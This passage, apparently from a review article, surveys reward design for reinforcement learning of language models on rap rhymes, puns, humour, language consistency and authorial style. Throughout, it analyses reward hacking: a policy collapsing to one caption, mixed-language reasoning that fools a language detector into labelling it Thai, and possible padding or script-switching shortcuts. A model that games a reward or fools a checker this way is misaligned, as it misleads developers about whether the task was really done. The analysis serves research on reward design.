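The printed costs also blur differences in the final vowel, which matters most. Replacing a final a with u should add 5 to the distance, but deleting the a and inserting a u adds 1 each, for a distance of 2. In that position, the measure therefore distinguishes close pairs such as i and e from other pairs, but not moderate mismatches from severe ones.

### A perfect rhyme that is worth nothing

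The easiest way to match five vowels is to use the same words twice. Ogawa and Kawahara therefore subtract a penalty for overlap in the last five written characters of each bar. The overlap is the number of distinct characters in both endings, divided by the number in either. The endings in "yamitsuki" and "daisuki" share one of nine distinct characters, an overlap of 0.11.

The total reward is

total = form + 4 × rhyme − 4 × overlap

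The form term sums four checks, each scored +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The output must have the right tags, it must have exactly two bars, each bar must contain 8 to 16 vowels and nasals, and the two lengths may differ by at most 4. If all four checks pass, the formula gives these totals for three outputs printed in the paper and two invented cases.

| Pair of bars | Rhyme | Overlap | Total |
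|---|---|---|---|
| "Hot waves surging up" / "Ignite a fire in the heart" | 1.000 | 0.11 | 7.56 |
| Strained back: a sensible bar, then a garbled one | 0.938 | 0 | 7.75 |
| Irises blooming / a dream blooming in the field | 0.224 | 0 | 4.90 |
| Endings aaiui and aaiue, no shared characters | 0.85 | 0 | 7.40 |
| The same five characters twice | 1.000 | 1 | 4.00 |

Repeating an ending earns four points for rhyme and loses all four to the penalty. But the rhyme score compares sounds, while the penalty compares written characters. A model could therefore rhyme a word with itself and avoid the penalty by writing it once in kanji and once in kana, the phonetic script, if the two versions share no characters. The paper does not report that the model did this.

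A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't measure meaning. The second bar about the strained back breaks off into the Latin letters "tai" and has no translation, but its vowels nearly match the first bar's, so it would get a slightly higher reward than the fluent pair about waves and fire.

### Better rhymes and more broken ones

GRPO can reinforce a rhyme only if some rollouts already contain one, so Ogawa and Kawahara first trained the model on synthetic examples. Another language model, Mistral Small 3.1, wrote 88,590 single bars on themes from a dictionary. A program grouped the bars by their last five vowels and nasals and paired those whose endings shared few characters, which produced 36,766 rhyming pairs. The two bars in a pair had different themes, so this stage taught the model the format and gave it examples of rhyme but no practice at keeping two lines on one subject.

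During GRPO, higher learning rates sometimes raised the total reward for a while before the output broke down. On the theme "burn", one model wrote a bar that ended in "tokutokutokutoku". The researchers therefore looked for a checkpoint with a rising rhyme reward, little broken formatting and no sharp loss of variety, rather than the one with the highest reward. They picked step 117 of the run with the lowest learning rate.

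Three people in their twenties who regularly listen to Japanese rap then rated outputs on 100 themes that the model had not seen in training. The baseline was the model after synthetic training but before GRPO.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating for rhyme length (1–5) | 2.39 | 2.38 |
| Rated 3 or higher for rhyme length | 23% | 27% |
| Rated 3 or higher for low repetition | 47% | 64% |
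| Rated 3 or higher for unpredictability | 9% | 22% |
| Collapsed outputs | 2% | 17% |

A collapsed output has broken tags, invalid Japanese, stray Latin letters or meaningless repetition. Under the rating scale, such outputs received the lowest mark for rhyme length. If the raters always followed this rule, the remaining outputs averaged about 2.42 before GRPO and 2.66 after. Training seems to have improved the rhymes in intact bars but broken enough other bars to cancel the gain in the overall average.

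The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.001, compared with the common value of 0.04. A stronger penalty or a check on meaning might have kept more bars intact, but the study tested neither.

### Revising a poem without knowing what a rhyme is

The earlier *Generate and Revise* (Zugarini, Pasqualini and colleagues, 2021) limited the damage by giving the policy a much smaller task. It splits the writing of a four-line poem among three networks. A generator writes a draft, a detector picks a word to replace, and a prompter supplies the replacement. Only the detector learns by reinforcement, through proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

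The detector receives +1 when the poem matches a target rhyme scheme, such as AABB, and −1 for every step before that. An attempt ends after 30 steps, so the total reward ranges from −30 to 1. Unlike the rap reward, it gives no credit for near-rhymes. The detector has no built-in information about what a rhyme is or that the ends of lines matter, and it can pick any word in the poem.

The prompter receives the target scheme as an input, and it learned from about 758,000 quatrains that a program had labelled by rhyme scheme. It has therefore already learned which words tend to suit a scheme when the detector learns where to make changes. In one AABB poem, the system replaced "ache" with "chill" to rhyme with "ill", and "brood" with "way" to rhyme with "play". The last line became "the children of the people's way", which rhymes but means less than the original.

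Training on a fixed set of ten drafts raised the average total reward from −10.2 to −1.2, which corresponds to about three steps per poem instead of twelve. With a fresh draft every time, the average rose only from −14.8 to −12.4, so much of the improvement on the small set may have come from learning those particular poems. Zugarini and colleagues collected no human ratings, reasoning that the reward measures rhyme directly. That is reasonable for the rhyme scheme, but it doesn't show whether the revised poems were better to read.

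### A clue that another model has to understand

In the word game Codenames, the quality of a clue depends on what a teammate guesses from it. One player sees which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue. The teammate sees the same words without the labels and tries to pick out the targets. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified version of the game to train three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

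When the policy gives a clue, it also says which targets the clue is meant to cover. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the clue and the shuffled board and makes that number of guesses. The judge is frozen, meaning that training does not change it. The reward is

(targets guessed / all targets) − (non-targets guessed / all non-targets) − (guesses not on the board / all guesses)

Suppose the targets are "tide", "wave", "salt" and "coral", and the non-targets are "fish", "oven" and "spoon". The policy gives the clue "ocean" for all four targets, and the judge guesses "tide", "wave", "coral" and "fish". These guesses include three of the four targets and one of the three non-targets, so the reward is 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.42. A clue for only two targets could earn at most 0.5 on this board, so the policy can earn more by linking more words, as long as the judge can still guess them.

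The policy never has to match a reference clue, and the formula doesn't specify what a good clue looks like. Any word can score well if the judge responds to it correctly. Simple rules block the obvious shortcuts, for example by giving −1 to a clue that is already on the board. The policy may still learn clues that work better for Gemini than for people, and Deshpande and colleagues list the judge's bias among the study's limitations.

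The same policy also trained as the guesser. For that task, the clue came from the data set, and the same formula scored the policy's own guesses without a judge.

Each board combines two topics, one for the targets and one for the non-targets. Claude Opus helped to expand a list of 50 topics to about 1,000 and supplied ten common and ten rare words for each. Training went through four levels:

- Simple boards use common target words, such as "tide" and "wave" for the ocean.
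- Moderate boards mix common and rare target words.
- Advanced boards use only rare ones, such as "pelagic" and "halocline".
- Expert boards take half the targets from the rare words and half from the common words of the non-target topic, so the clue has to single out a subset.

This order lets the policy succeed on easy boards before it trains on boards where most clues fail. The training set had 3,680 examples, and training used no KL penalty.

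### What the word game did to models of different sizes

Deshpande and colleagues tested the models on 23 measures of creativity across ten tasks, and on four reasoning benchmarks. In one creativity task, the model lists ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The researchers ran this task 100 times and counted the different words among the 1,000 listed. In the table, AIME is a mathematics competition and GPQA-Diamond is a test of graduate-level science.

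| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words per thousand | 201 → 101 | 158 → 106 | 259 → 283 |
| Creativity of short stories, rated by a judge | 2.28 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 2.86 |
| Creativity measures that improved, of 23 | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| AIME 2024 | 43% → 57% | 67% → 70% | 80% → 67% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41% → 47% | 53% → 55% | 61% → 59% |

The paper concludes that the smaller models became better at reasoning but less creative, while the largest became more creative but slightly less precise. The smaller models' clearest loss was in variety. The 1.7B model's vocabulary on the unrelated-words task halved, although it became slightly better at explaining cartoon captions and solving practical problems with odd tools. Most of the 8B model's gains were small. Its drop on AIME amounts to four of 30 problems, too few to support a firm conclusion.

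The 8B model also got worse at Connections, the puzzle that most resembles Codenames. In this *New York Times* game, players sort 16 words into four groups. The share of puzzles that the model solved completely fell from 50.8% to 47.2%. After training, it reasoned at greater length and put a word into more than one group 17 times, compared with 7 before. Codenames training had never required it to use each word exactly once. With reasoning switched off, the model solved the same share of puzzles before and after training.

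Deshpande and colleagues suggest that a small model earns its reward by getting easy boards right, while a larger model already gets those right and has to search more widely. They can't confirm this because they did not run the same algorithm on a task without word association, so some of the changes may come from reinforcement learning in general.

### Puns with two meanings and no joke

A program can partly recognise the form of a pun. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest", in which the last word has two meanings at once. In 2019, Luo and colleagues built Pun-GAN, a system that rewarded this kind of double meaning. A classifier estimated which senses of the pun word a sentence supported, and reinforcement learning favoured sentences that supported two.

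According to *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), Pun-GAN's drawback was that it tended to write generic sentences that were ambiguous without being good puns. A sentence like "The interest was low" fits both money and curiosity, but it isn't funny. In the banker sentence, by contrast, "banker" supports the money meaning and "lost" supports the curiosity meaning. Kao and colleagues (2016) measured both ambiguity and the degree to which different words support different meanings, and used the two together to predict how funny people would find a pun.

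A sentence can include both meanings of a pun, with separate support for each, and still miss the effect. Loakman and colleagues describe a tendency in large language models that other researchers call lazy pun generation, as in "The sailor's pay was docked after he struggled to dock on time". The word appears once for each meaning, so the reader has nothing to work out.

### Predicting a laugh

In Codenames, a guess is right or wrong, because the board has an answer key. Humour has no such key, so a reward has to estimate how people would react. Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, combined two estimates. A humour judge learned from people's ratings of captions for *New Yorker* cartoons. A second term, CoVO, scored captions for being surprising yet relevant:

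CoVO = λ₁ × log p(cartoon | caption) − λ₂ × log p(caption | cartoon)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, and "cartoon" stands for a written description of the drawing. The formula favours a caption that is improbable given the cartoon but still lets a model infer what the cartoon shows. It draws on the theory that a joke breaks an expectation and then makes sense of the break through a second reading. A frozen language model computed both probabilities, averaged over tokens.

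The starting policy had already learned from captions in the top 10% of human ratings. At a low learning rate, GRPO barely changed it. With every mix of rewards, more than 70% of the captions were identical to the starting model's, and the humour score stayed flat. At higher learning rates, the score could rise from about 0.85 to 1.09, but the policy then gave all 44 validation cartoons the same caption, which was "sorry" in some runs and "myth" in others. Lange had hoped CoVO would prevent this collapse, but with CoVO it happened at a lower learning rate than with the humour judge alone.

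Lange tried removing the KL penalty, using larger groups and switching to PPO, but none of these helped. A trivial reward for captions above a minimum length rose as expected, so the algorithm was working, which suggests that the original reward was the problem. Lange also tried to repair the judge by adding nonsense captions with a score of zero to its training data. The judge learned to spot the synthetic nonsense almost perfectly, but its accuracy on human captions fell from 81% to 62%, and the repeated "sorry" still outscored real captions too often for Lange to continue.

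On unseen cartoons, the judge picked the better of two captions 65% of the time. Its mistakes suggest what it had learned. For a cartoon of hunters camped on a mammoth's back, people preferred "Pachydermatologists", which casts the hunters as a skin complaint, but the judge picked "I prefer it to the spray".

A second task, changing one word of a news headline to make it funny, showed the problem more clearly. One edit changed "Florida politics" to "tree politics" in a headline about Puerto Rican migration. People rated it 0.4 out of 3, but a separate judge trained on headlines predicted 2.94. Another edit had a butler bring Donald Trump a comb instead of a Coke. People rated it 2.6 because it plays on jokes about Trump's hair, but the judge predicted 0.23. The judge rewarded unexpected words whether or not they led to a second meaning.

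Rewarding surprise also made the headlines less varied. The starting model used "hair" as its replacement word 82 times, and the model trained on CoVO used it 126 times. The frozen model gave each use a low probability, regardless of how often the policy had already made the same joke.

In a final test, 46 people ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons. They put the human caption first in 66.4% of rankings, the starting model's in 18.9% and the GRPO model's in 14.7%. Overall, the two models' captions did not differ significantly. The result does not rule out a humour reward that works, because the policy started from well-chosen captions and the judge was least reliable among the funniest ones.

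### Choosing good jokes instead of rewarding new ones

HumorGen obtained better results from the choice of training examples than from a reward. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, had two larger models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, using six comic personas such as a cynic and an absurdist. A judge, Llama 3.3 70B, compared the jokes in pairs and ranked them. The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter model in three ways:

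- Supervised fine-tuning used the ten best jokes for each prompt.
- DPO continued from that model with pairs of high-ranked and low-ranked jokes.
- Offline GRPO also continued from it, using all 24 jokes with advantages computed from their fixed rankings.

On 400 new prompts, the same judge gave the fine-tuned model a rating of 1128, the DPO model 1124 and the offline GRPO model 1071. A different judge rated the DPO model slightly above the fine-tuned one, so the two were effectively tied, and offline GRPO ranked behind both. The fine-tuned model also ranked above several much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

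Ajayi and Mitra blame the spread of the rankings. A few excellent jokes raised each group's mean so much that the median joke had an advantage of −0.48, and training mostly pushed against weak jokes instead of reinforcing strong ones. The low-ranked jokes may also have hurt because offline GRPO still trained on them, though with less weight, whereas fine-tuning left them out.

The comparison is weak evidence about ordinary GRPO, because the offline version never scored the policy's own new jokes. It therefore could not discover a joke that the teachers had missed or correct a habit the policy had picked up during training. The ranking was also not a reliable guide to what people find funny. In a blind test on 60 pairs of jokes, three people all agreed on only 31.7%, and the judge matched the human consensus on 58.3%.

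## Rewarding the use of one language

People often disagree about whether a joke is funny but rarely about which language a text is in, and free software can usually identify the language. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and after reinforcement learning for correct answers, this working often mixes languages. Developers began to reward the choice of language because of this side effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero only for correct answers and the right format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it sometimes combined English and Chinese in a single response. *Magistral* (2025) reports that in early experiments by the French company Mistral, models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The text was coherent, but Mistral wanted the model to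 reason in the user's language.

### Why training for correct answers changes the language

A reward for correct answers does not depend on the language of the reasoning, so GRPO reinforces whichever language leads to more correct answers. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) followed a small model through training and tested it on mathematics problems in English. Among responses to the same problem, those that mixed languages scored higher on average than those in one language. They therefore tended to have higher advantages, and the measured rate of mixing rose from 25% to 100%.

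When the question isn't in English, the reasoning can switch to English altogether. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports training Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems in Ukrainian. On the test problems, the share of Ukrainian words in the model's reasoning fell from about 83% to 0.3%, while accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. Most of the change came between training steps 100 and 250. In one example, the model reasons in Ukrainian at step 100 and gets the answer wrong, then reasons in English at step 200 and gets it right. Each such success makes English more likely in later rollouts.

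Harder problems strengthen the effect. The same study trained a small Qwen model on Korean school problems, and after 2,000 updates 94% of the words in its reasoning were still Korean. When the training data also included harder problems, the share was 14.5% on the same test. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found more mixing on harder problems. The final answers mostly stayed in the user's language, so checking only those would miss much of the mixing.

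### How three developers reward consistency

DeepSeek added a language reward when it trained R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1:

language reward = words of the reasoning in the target language / all words of the reasoning

The training program adds this share to the rest of the reward, whether or not the answer is correct.

Mistral gives a fixed bonus of 0.1 when the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language. To check this, its program removes formulas and code, then runs a language classifier on each of the three parts. A response in the right format earns 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9. Mistral also translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages, so that the model had to practise reasoning in them.

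In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained their model, M-Thinker, to reason and answer only in the question's language. They used langdetect, a program that estimates which languages a text contains. If it finds any other language in the reasoning or the answer, the response gets −1, even if the answer is correct. A response that passes gets 0 for a wrong answer and between 1 and 2 for a correct one. A correct answer scores higher the more closely its reasoning matches the intermediate results of the model's own English solution, as estimated by DeepSeek-V3.

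The table compares the rewards for a Thai question. It omits DeepSeek's format reward and assumes that DeepSeek gives one point for a correct answer.

| Response | DeepSeek-R1 | Magistral | M-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all in Thai | 2 | 1.1 | 1 to 2 |
| Correct, all in English | 1 | 1.0 | −1 |
| Wrong, all in Thai | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Magistral's reward scores a correct answer in the wrong language much higher than a wrong answer in the right one. M-Thinker's reverses that order, and DeepSeek's scores the two equally under this assumption.

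The order matters most when the model rarely uses the target language. Suppose a Korean question gets eight rollouts: four correct ones in English, three wrong ones in English, and a wrong one in Korean. Zhang and colleagues tested a soft reward modelled on Mistral's, with 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language. The mean reward is then about 0.46 and the Korean rollout's advantage is −0.36, so training makes Korean rarer. Under M-Thinker's penalty, the Korean rollout gets 0 and the others get −1, so its advantage is about +0.88. If all eight rollouts are in English, the penalty gives them the same reward and so provides no training signal, while the soft reward still reinforces the correct ones.

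Zhang and colleagues got results that fit this arithmetic. They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. The table gives averages over these languages on MMATH, a set of 374 math problems.

| | 1.5B: right language | 1.5B: correct | 7B: right language | 7B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 35% | 8% | 59% |
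| Reward for correctness only | 0% | 50% | 0% | 66% |
| Soft language bonus | 0% | 47% | 76% | 57% |
| M-Thinker, one round | 99% | 36% | 99% | 57% |
| M-Thinker, two rounds | 99% | 43% | 99% | 62% |

The soft bonus had no visible effect on the smaller model's language. It worked for four languages in the larger model, but that model never reasoned consistently in Korean.

A small bonus can be enough if the model already uses the target language often. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such a bonus on a four-billion-parameter model after supervised training on reasoning examples in five languages. Before reinforcement learning, between 59% and 97% of the lines in the model's reasoning were in the right language, depending on the language. With the bonus, the range was 90% to 97%.

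### The cost in accuracy

DeepSeek tested its language reward by training a seven-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but held steady with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people preferred the more readable text. Mistral reports that its bonus minimized language mixing while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks.

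Other studies found larger losses in accuracy. In the table above, one round of M-Thinker's training left the smaller model 14 points and the larger model about nine points less accurate than training for correctness alone did. The Ukrainian study also tried a language reward, which almost completely prevented the switch to English but reduced the gain in accuracy.

How much this reward lowers accuracy probably depends on how much worse a model reasons in the user's language than in English. Mistral kept most of its problems in English and translated the rest into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian, all widely used languages. *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) included Thai, Bengali and Swahili, in which models have seen far less text. Its results for Qwen2.5-7B on MMATH, averaged over ten languages, were as follows.

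| | Correct | Correct and in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Reward for correctness and format | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Language reward added | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| LANG | 29.4% | 28.6% |

The language reward lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, but it made nearly all the correct responses readable to the user. A developer who compared the runs with and without it on accuracy alone would have left the reward out, and the resulting model would hardly ever have answered correctly in the user's language.

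LANG, the method in the last row, tries to avoid this drawback by giving the model hints during training. Its reward is 1 if the answer, the format and the language are all right, and 0 otherwise. In a language the model handles badly, all the rollouts in a group may get 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Fan and colleagues therefore add a hint to the prompt, taken from a worked solution in the question's language. The hint starts as the whole solution and shrinks to nothing during training, more slowly for languages in which the model seldom succeeds. When the researchers kept the hints at a fixed length, the model earned higher rewards in training but did worse on the test, where it had no hints and often repeated itself.

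LANG's result suggests that rewarding the use of one language usually lowers performance partly because the model produces too few successful rollouts in that language. It doesn't show that a model can be made consistent without lowering performance, because the run without a language reward had no worked solutions to learn from.

### How a model can pass as Thai

Zhang and colleagues measured M-Thinker's consistency with langdetect, the same program that supplied the reward. A policy that had learned to fool langdetect would also have scored close to 99%.

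Wang and colleagues found this behaviour when they reproduced M-Thinker's training on newer models. One example is a response to a Thai question about the probability that a randomly chosen odd number below 2010 has a reciprocal with a finite decimal expansion. The response restates the question in Thai, then reasons in a mixture of languages. One line begins with the Thai for "because if n has another factor", continues with the Chinese for "does not satisfy" and ends with the English word "condition". The final answer, 202, is correct. When the researchers ran langdetect on the response, it returned Thai with a probability above 99.9999%.

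That number is the program's confidence in its label for the whole text, not the share of the text that is in Thai. A response can therefore contain a lot of English and Chinese and still pass, as long as it has enough Thai for the program to label it Thai.

The policy trained with the simple bonus of 0.1 faced a similar check on the whole response, but in that run the check largely worked. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to M-Thinker's judge, which rewarded matching an English solution. That reward encouraged the policy to keep the English and Chinese patterns in which it reasoned best, while the language check required the response to look Thai. Mixed text satisfied both. The detector had the same weakness in both runs, but only M-Thinker's reward encouraged the policy to exploit it.

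### Checking each line

Wang and colleagues' own method, Progressive Code-Switching (PCS), applies langdetect to each line after removing the mathematics:

consistency = lines in the target language / lines in any language

Before reinforcement learning, the model trains on English solutions in which 30% of the lines have been translated. During reinforcement learning, a correct response earns 1, or 1.1 if its language consistency reaches a threshold. Lines that contain only formulas do not count toward consistency. The threshold starts at 10% and rises by ten points whenever at least 90% of the correct responses reach it, up to a limit of 95%.

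The gradual increase helped accuracy. With a variant that simply gave a higher reward for a larger share of target-language lines, the language changed faster, but accuracy was lower throughout training. The KL penalty hindered the language change, because a policy that changes language has to move far from its reference model. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the reference model with the current policy whenever the divergence grew too large.

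The researchers counted a response as successful if it was correct and had at least a given share of its lines in the right language. At a threshold of 80%, M-Thinker and PCS performed almost equally, with M-Thinker succeeding on 38.2% of MMATH problems and PCS on 37.9%. At 95%, M-Thinker fell to 22.9%, while PCS fell only to 34.3%.

### Response, line, word or character

Checking the language line by line creates a new shortcut, since a model can put a lot of English into one long line and keep the other lines short. The table compares four invented responses to a Korean question. It assumes that a detector labels a text or a line by the language of most of its words. A response fails the script check if it contains any letters from another writing system.

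| Response | Whole-response label | Korean lines | Korean words | Script check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine lines of 5 Korean words, one line of 55 English words | English | 90% | 45% | Fail |
| Ten lines, each with 6 Korean and 4 English words | Korean | 100% | 60% | Fail |
| Five Korean and five English lines, then 30 lines of Korean filler, all of equal length | Korean | 88% | 88% | Fail |
| 99 Korean words and one English technical term | Korean | 100% | 99% | Fail |

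Wang and colleagues looked for the first pattern in their own model. For four of the five languages, its longest lines were longer than those of the other trained models, a possible sign of packing. They used DeepSeek-V3, which had played no part in the reward, to check whether each response's longest line mixed languages. Only 0.7% to 1.6% did. This makes packing unlikely, but the test did not cover mixing within shorter lines, where the second pattern could still go undetected.

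A word count like DeepSeek's catches both patterns, because every English word lowers the score wherever it appears. But padding can raise the score. In the third response, the filler raises the share of Korean words from 50% to 88% without replacing any of the English. *DeepSeek-R1* does not report that the model padded its responses this way. A word count also penalizes harmless borrowings. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, 15% to 20% of the words were often English even when the reasoning stayed in the target language, partly because of technical terms in Latin letters.

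A script check is the strictest of these measures and needs no language detector. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one to teach a model Tibetan. The main reward used a multilingual model to compare the meaning of an output with that of a reference text, so a half-Chinese output could have scored well. The script check adds one point if the output doesn't mix languages. It works for Tibetan because Chinese and English use other scripts, but it couldn't tell French from English. The size of the reward also matters, because similarity of meaning is worth up to 1.5 points. A mixed output with a perfect score for meaning would still earn more than a purely Tibetan one that scored less than a third of the maximum for meaning.

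## Rewarding resemblance to an author or to human writing

Software can recognise Thai or Korean, but no ready-made test exists for Jane Austen's style, and few readers could write down rules for it. Her novels provide examples, though, and a developer can use a measure learned from examples when rules are harder to supply. A classifier learns to recognise a named style, such as formal or ironic. A similarity model scores how alike two texts are, so it can compare a rollout with a passage by the target author. A discriminator learns to tell human writing from the policy's, and the policy's reward rises with the probability the discriminator assigns to its text being human.

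### Word preferences and named styles

Singh, Verma and Srinivasan (2020), in *Incorporating Stylistic Lexical Preferences in Generative Language Models*, reduced an author's style to six numbers. They marked words as literary, colloquial, abstract, concrete, subjective or objective, and recorded what share of an author's words fell into each category. Abraham Lincoln, for example, favoured abstract words such as "freedom", and Rudyard Kipling concrete ones such as "gongs". The reward was

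reward = 1 / (error + 0.05)

where the error is the root-mean-square difference between the six shares in the generated text and the author's own. Unlike a count of exclamation marks, this reward has a target. Using too many abstract words lowers it just as using too few does.

Training GPT-2 on this reward lowered the average error for ten authors from 0.283 to 0.214. Fine-tuning on each author's books without the reward had not lowered it. However, the reward changed the subject as well as the vocabulary. Given a passage of fiction about an army officer and his servant, the model trained to match Albert Einstein continued with "the experimental method of physics". Einstein used words like "observations" and "theory" because he wrote about physics, so rewarding the model for using his words also led it to write about physics.

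Later work replaced word lists with classifiers trained on labelled texts. De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, trained Llama 2 7B to write in several styles at once, using one classifier for each. When the reward was a plain sum of the classifiers' probabilities, which can favour the easier style, only 38.5% of responses were both negative and informal. The best method raised this to 60.25% by adjusting each classifier's weight in the reward during training. It based the weights on the gradients of the classifiers' losses, which are larger when a text is further from the target style.

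The classifiers that supplied the rewards also produced these percentages. De Langis and colleagues point out that a model could satisfy a classifier for positive text by answering every prompt with "This is great, I love it!", so they also measured fluency and repetition.

A similarity score can use any passage as its target, whereas a classifier can identify only the labels it was trained on, and a label like "formal" fits thousands of writers.

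### Building a judge of authorial similarity

In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) trained four eight-billion-parameter models, each to imitate a different book: Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Thomas Hardy's *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* and Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*.

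Most of the reward comes from an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can calculate how similar they are. Developers usually train such models to match meaning, for uses such as search. Before further training, the one that Liu and colleagues chose gave passages by the same author an average similarity of 0.720 and passages by different authors 0.664, a difference too small to guide a policy.

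They therefore fine-tuned it on authorship verification, the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. The material came from 978 books by 489 authors on Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, in four subject categories such as adventure stories and historical fiction. The training pairs were of three kinds:

- Passages from two different books by one author have the label 1.
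- Passages by two different authors in the same subject category have the label 0.
- For labels in between, a program removed 10% to 90% of the sentences in each passage, and a language model wrote replacements.

If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of sentences replaced in the two passages, the label for a pair with replacements is

label = ((1 − r₁²) × (1 − r₂²))², rounded to the nearest tenth

Two passages by the same author get a label of 0.7 when 30% of their sentences are replaced, and two passages by different authors get 0.3 when half are replaced. Labels above 0.5 come only from same-author pairs, and labels below 0.5 come only from different-author pairs.

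The in-between labels are meant to make the reward rise gradually as the imitation improves, since a group of rollouts that all score 0 gives GRPO no learning signal. But the formula is a rule of thumb, and Liu and colleagues don't compare its labels with readers' judgements.

For authors the judge had not seen in training, the average similarity after fine-tuning was 0.679 between passages by the same author and 0.273 between passages by different authors. The results by passage length in the paper's appendix imply a smaller difference, with averages of about 0.64 and 0.36. In either case, the separation is much clearer than before fine-tuning.

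For reporting, Liu and colleagues convert the raw similarity s to a calibrated score:

score = (s − a) / (b − a), limited to the range from 0 to 1

A quarter of different-author pairs have a similarity below a, and three quarters of same-author pairs have a similarity below b. A score of 1 therefore means that a story resembles the author's text more closely than three quarters of same-author pairs resemble each other. Training used the raw similarity rather than this score.

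### Content, completeness and the scores

A policy rewarded only for similarity could write fluent imitations with no plot or ending, so the full reward has three parts:

reward = 0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness

The style score is the similarity between the story and a passage from the target book. For the content score, a small language model, OpenChat 3.5, rates grammar, clarity, coherence and concision from 0 to 9, and a program divides the rating by ten. The model is instructed to halve the rating if the story doesn't follow the assigned plot, and to give at most 2 if the story names the author or the book. The completeness score is 1 for a story of 1,200 to 1,600 words and decreases for shorter or longer stories. It is 0 if the story is under 500 words or its last line is not "THE END".

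With these weights, a model can earn a higher reward by ignoring the assigned plot if doing so brings its style closer to the author's. For 1,500-word passages, the appendix gives an average similarity of 0.35 for different authors and 0.66 for the same author. Raising similarity from 0.35 to 0.66 adds 0.19 to the reward. Ignoring the plot lowers a content rating of 8 to 4, which subtracts only 0.12. Liu and colleagues report only style scores for the finished models, so readers can't tell whether any of them gave up the plot for style.

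The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.0005). In tests on the Twain model, values of 0.002 and above limited the reward and made training unstable near the end. The table gives the average calibrated style scores on plots held out of GRPO training.

| Target author | Trained model (8B) | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 0.984 | 0.521 |
| Mark Twain | 0.962 | 0.663 |
| Thomas Hardy | 0.819 | 0.511 |
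| Charles Dickens | 0.807 | 0.370 |

The other model in the table, gpt-oss-120B, is a much larger open model from OpenAI that was not trained on this reward. Sample passages in the prompt raised its scores by less than 0.07. Liu and colleagues suggest that Hardy and Dickens were harder because the models failed to reproduce Hardy's dialect and the French expressions in *A Tale of Two Cities*.

### Style or subject matter?

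The Austen model's score is suspiciously high. With the appendix's values of a and b for 1,500-word passages, an average pair of real passages by one author would score about 0.74. By the judge's measure, the generated stories therefore resemble *Pride and Prejudice* more closely than two books by the same author usually resemble each other. This may be partly because the model imitates a single book, while each real pair comes from two. But the policy may also be exaggerating whatever features raise the judge's score.

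Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may still respond to shared words and meaning, since it began as a model for matching meaning. They paired passages within a subject category so that the judge couldn't separate authors by genre alone, and kept *Pride and Prejudice* and *Tess* out of its training data so that it couldn't have memorised those books.

Even with both precautions, the judge could reward topic rather than style. Austen's category, fiction about young women, is broad, and a judge could recognise her work by its country balls and visiting clergymen as well as by its irony. A policy could then raise its score by adding balls and clergymen to its stories. A test could compare the judge's scores for an Austen scene retold in plain modern prose and a story about a submarine written in Austen's voice. If the retold scene scored higher, the judge would be measuring mostly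 subject matter. The study includes no such test and no human readers, and the same judge supplied both the reward and the final scores.

### A discriminator that learns alongside the policy

A fixed judge continues to reward an exaggerated feature no matter how common it becomes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a measure that changes during training. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), trains a discriminator alongside the policy. Each round of training has five steps:

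1. The policy writes a group of rollouts for each prompt.
2. A pass-or-fail check decides which rollouts succeed at the task.
3. A feature map, written φ, reduces each response to the features that the developer wants to compare.
4. The discriminator estimates the probability D that these features came from a human response. The rollout's reward is D if it passed the check and 0 if it failed, and GRPO updates the policy.
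5. The discriminator trains on human responses and on rollouts that passed.

If a feature occurs in a share h of human responses and a share m of the policy's, the best possible discriminator that looks only at this feature gives

D = h / (h + m)

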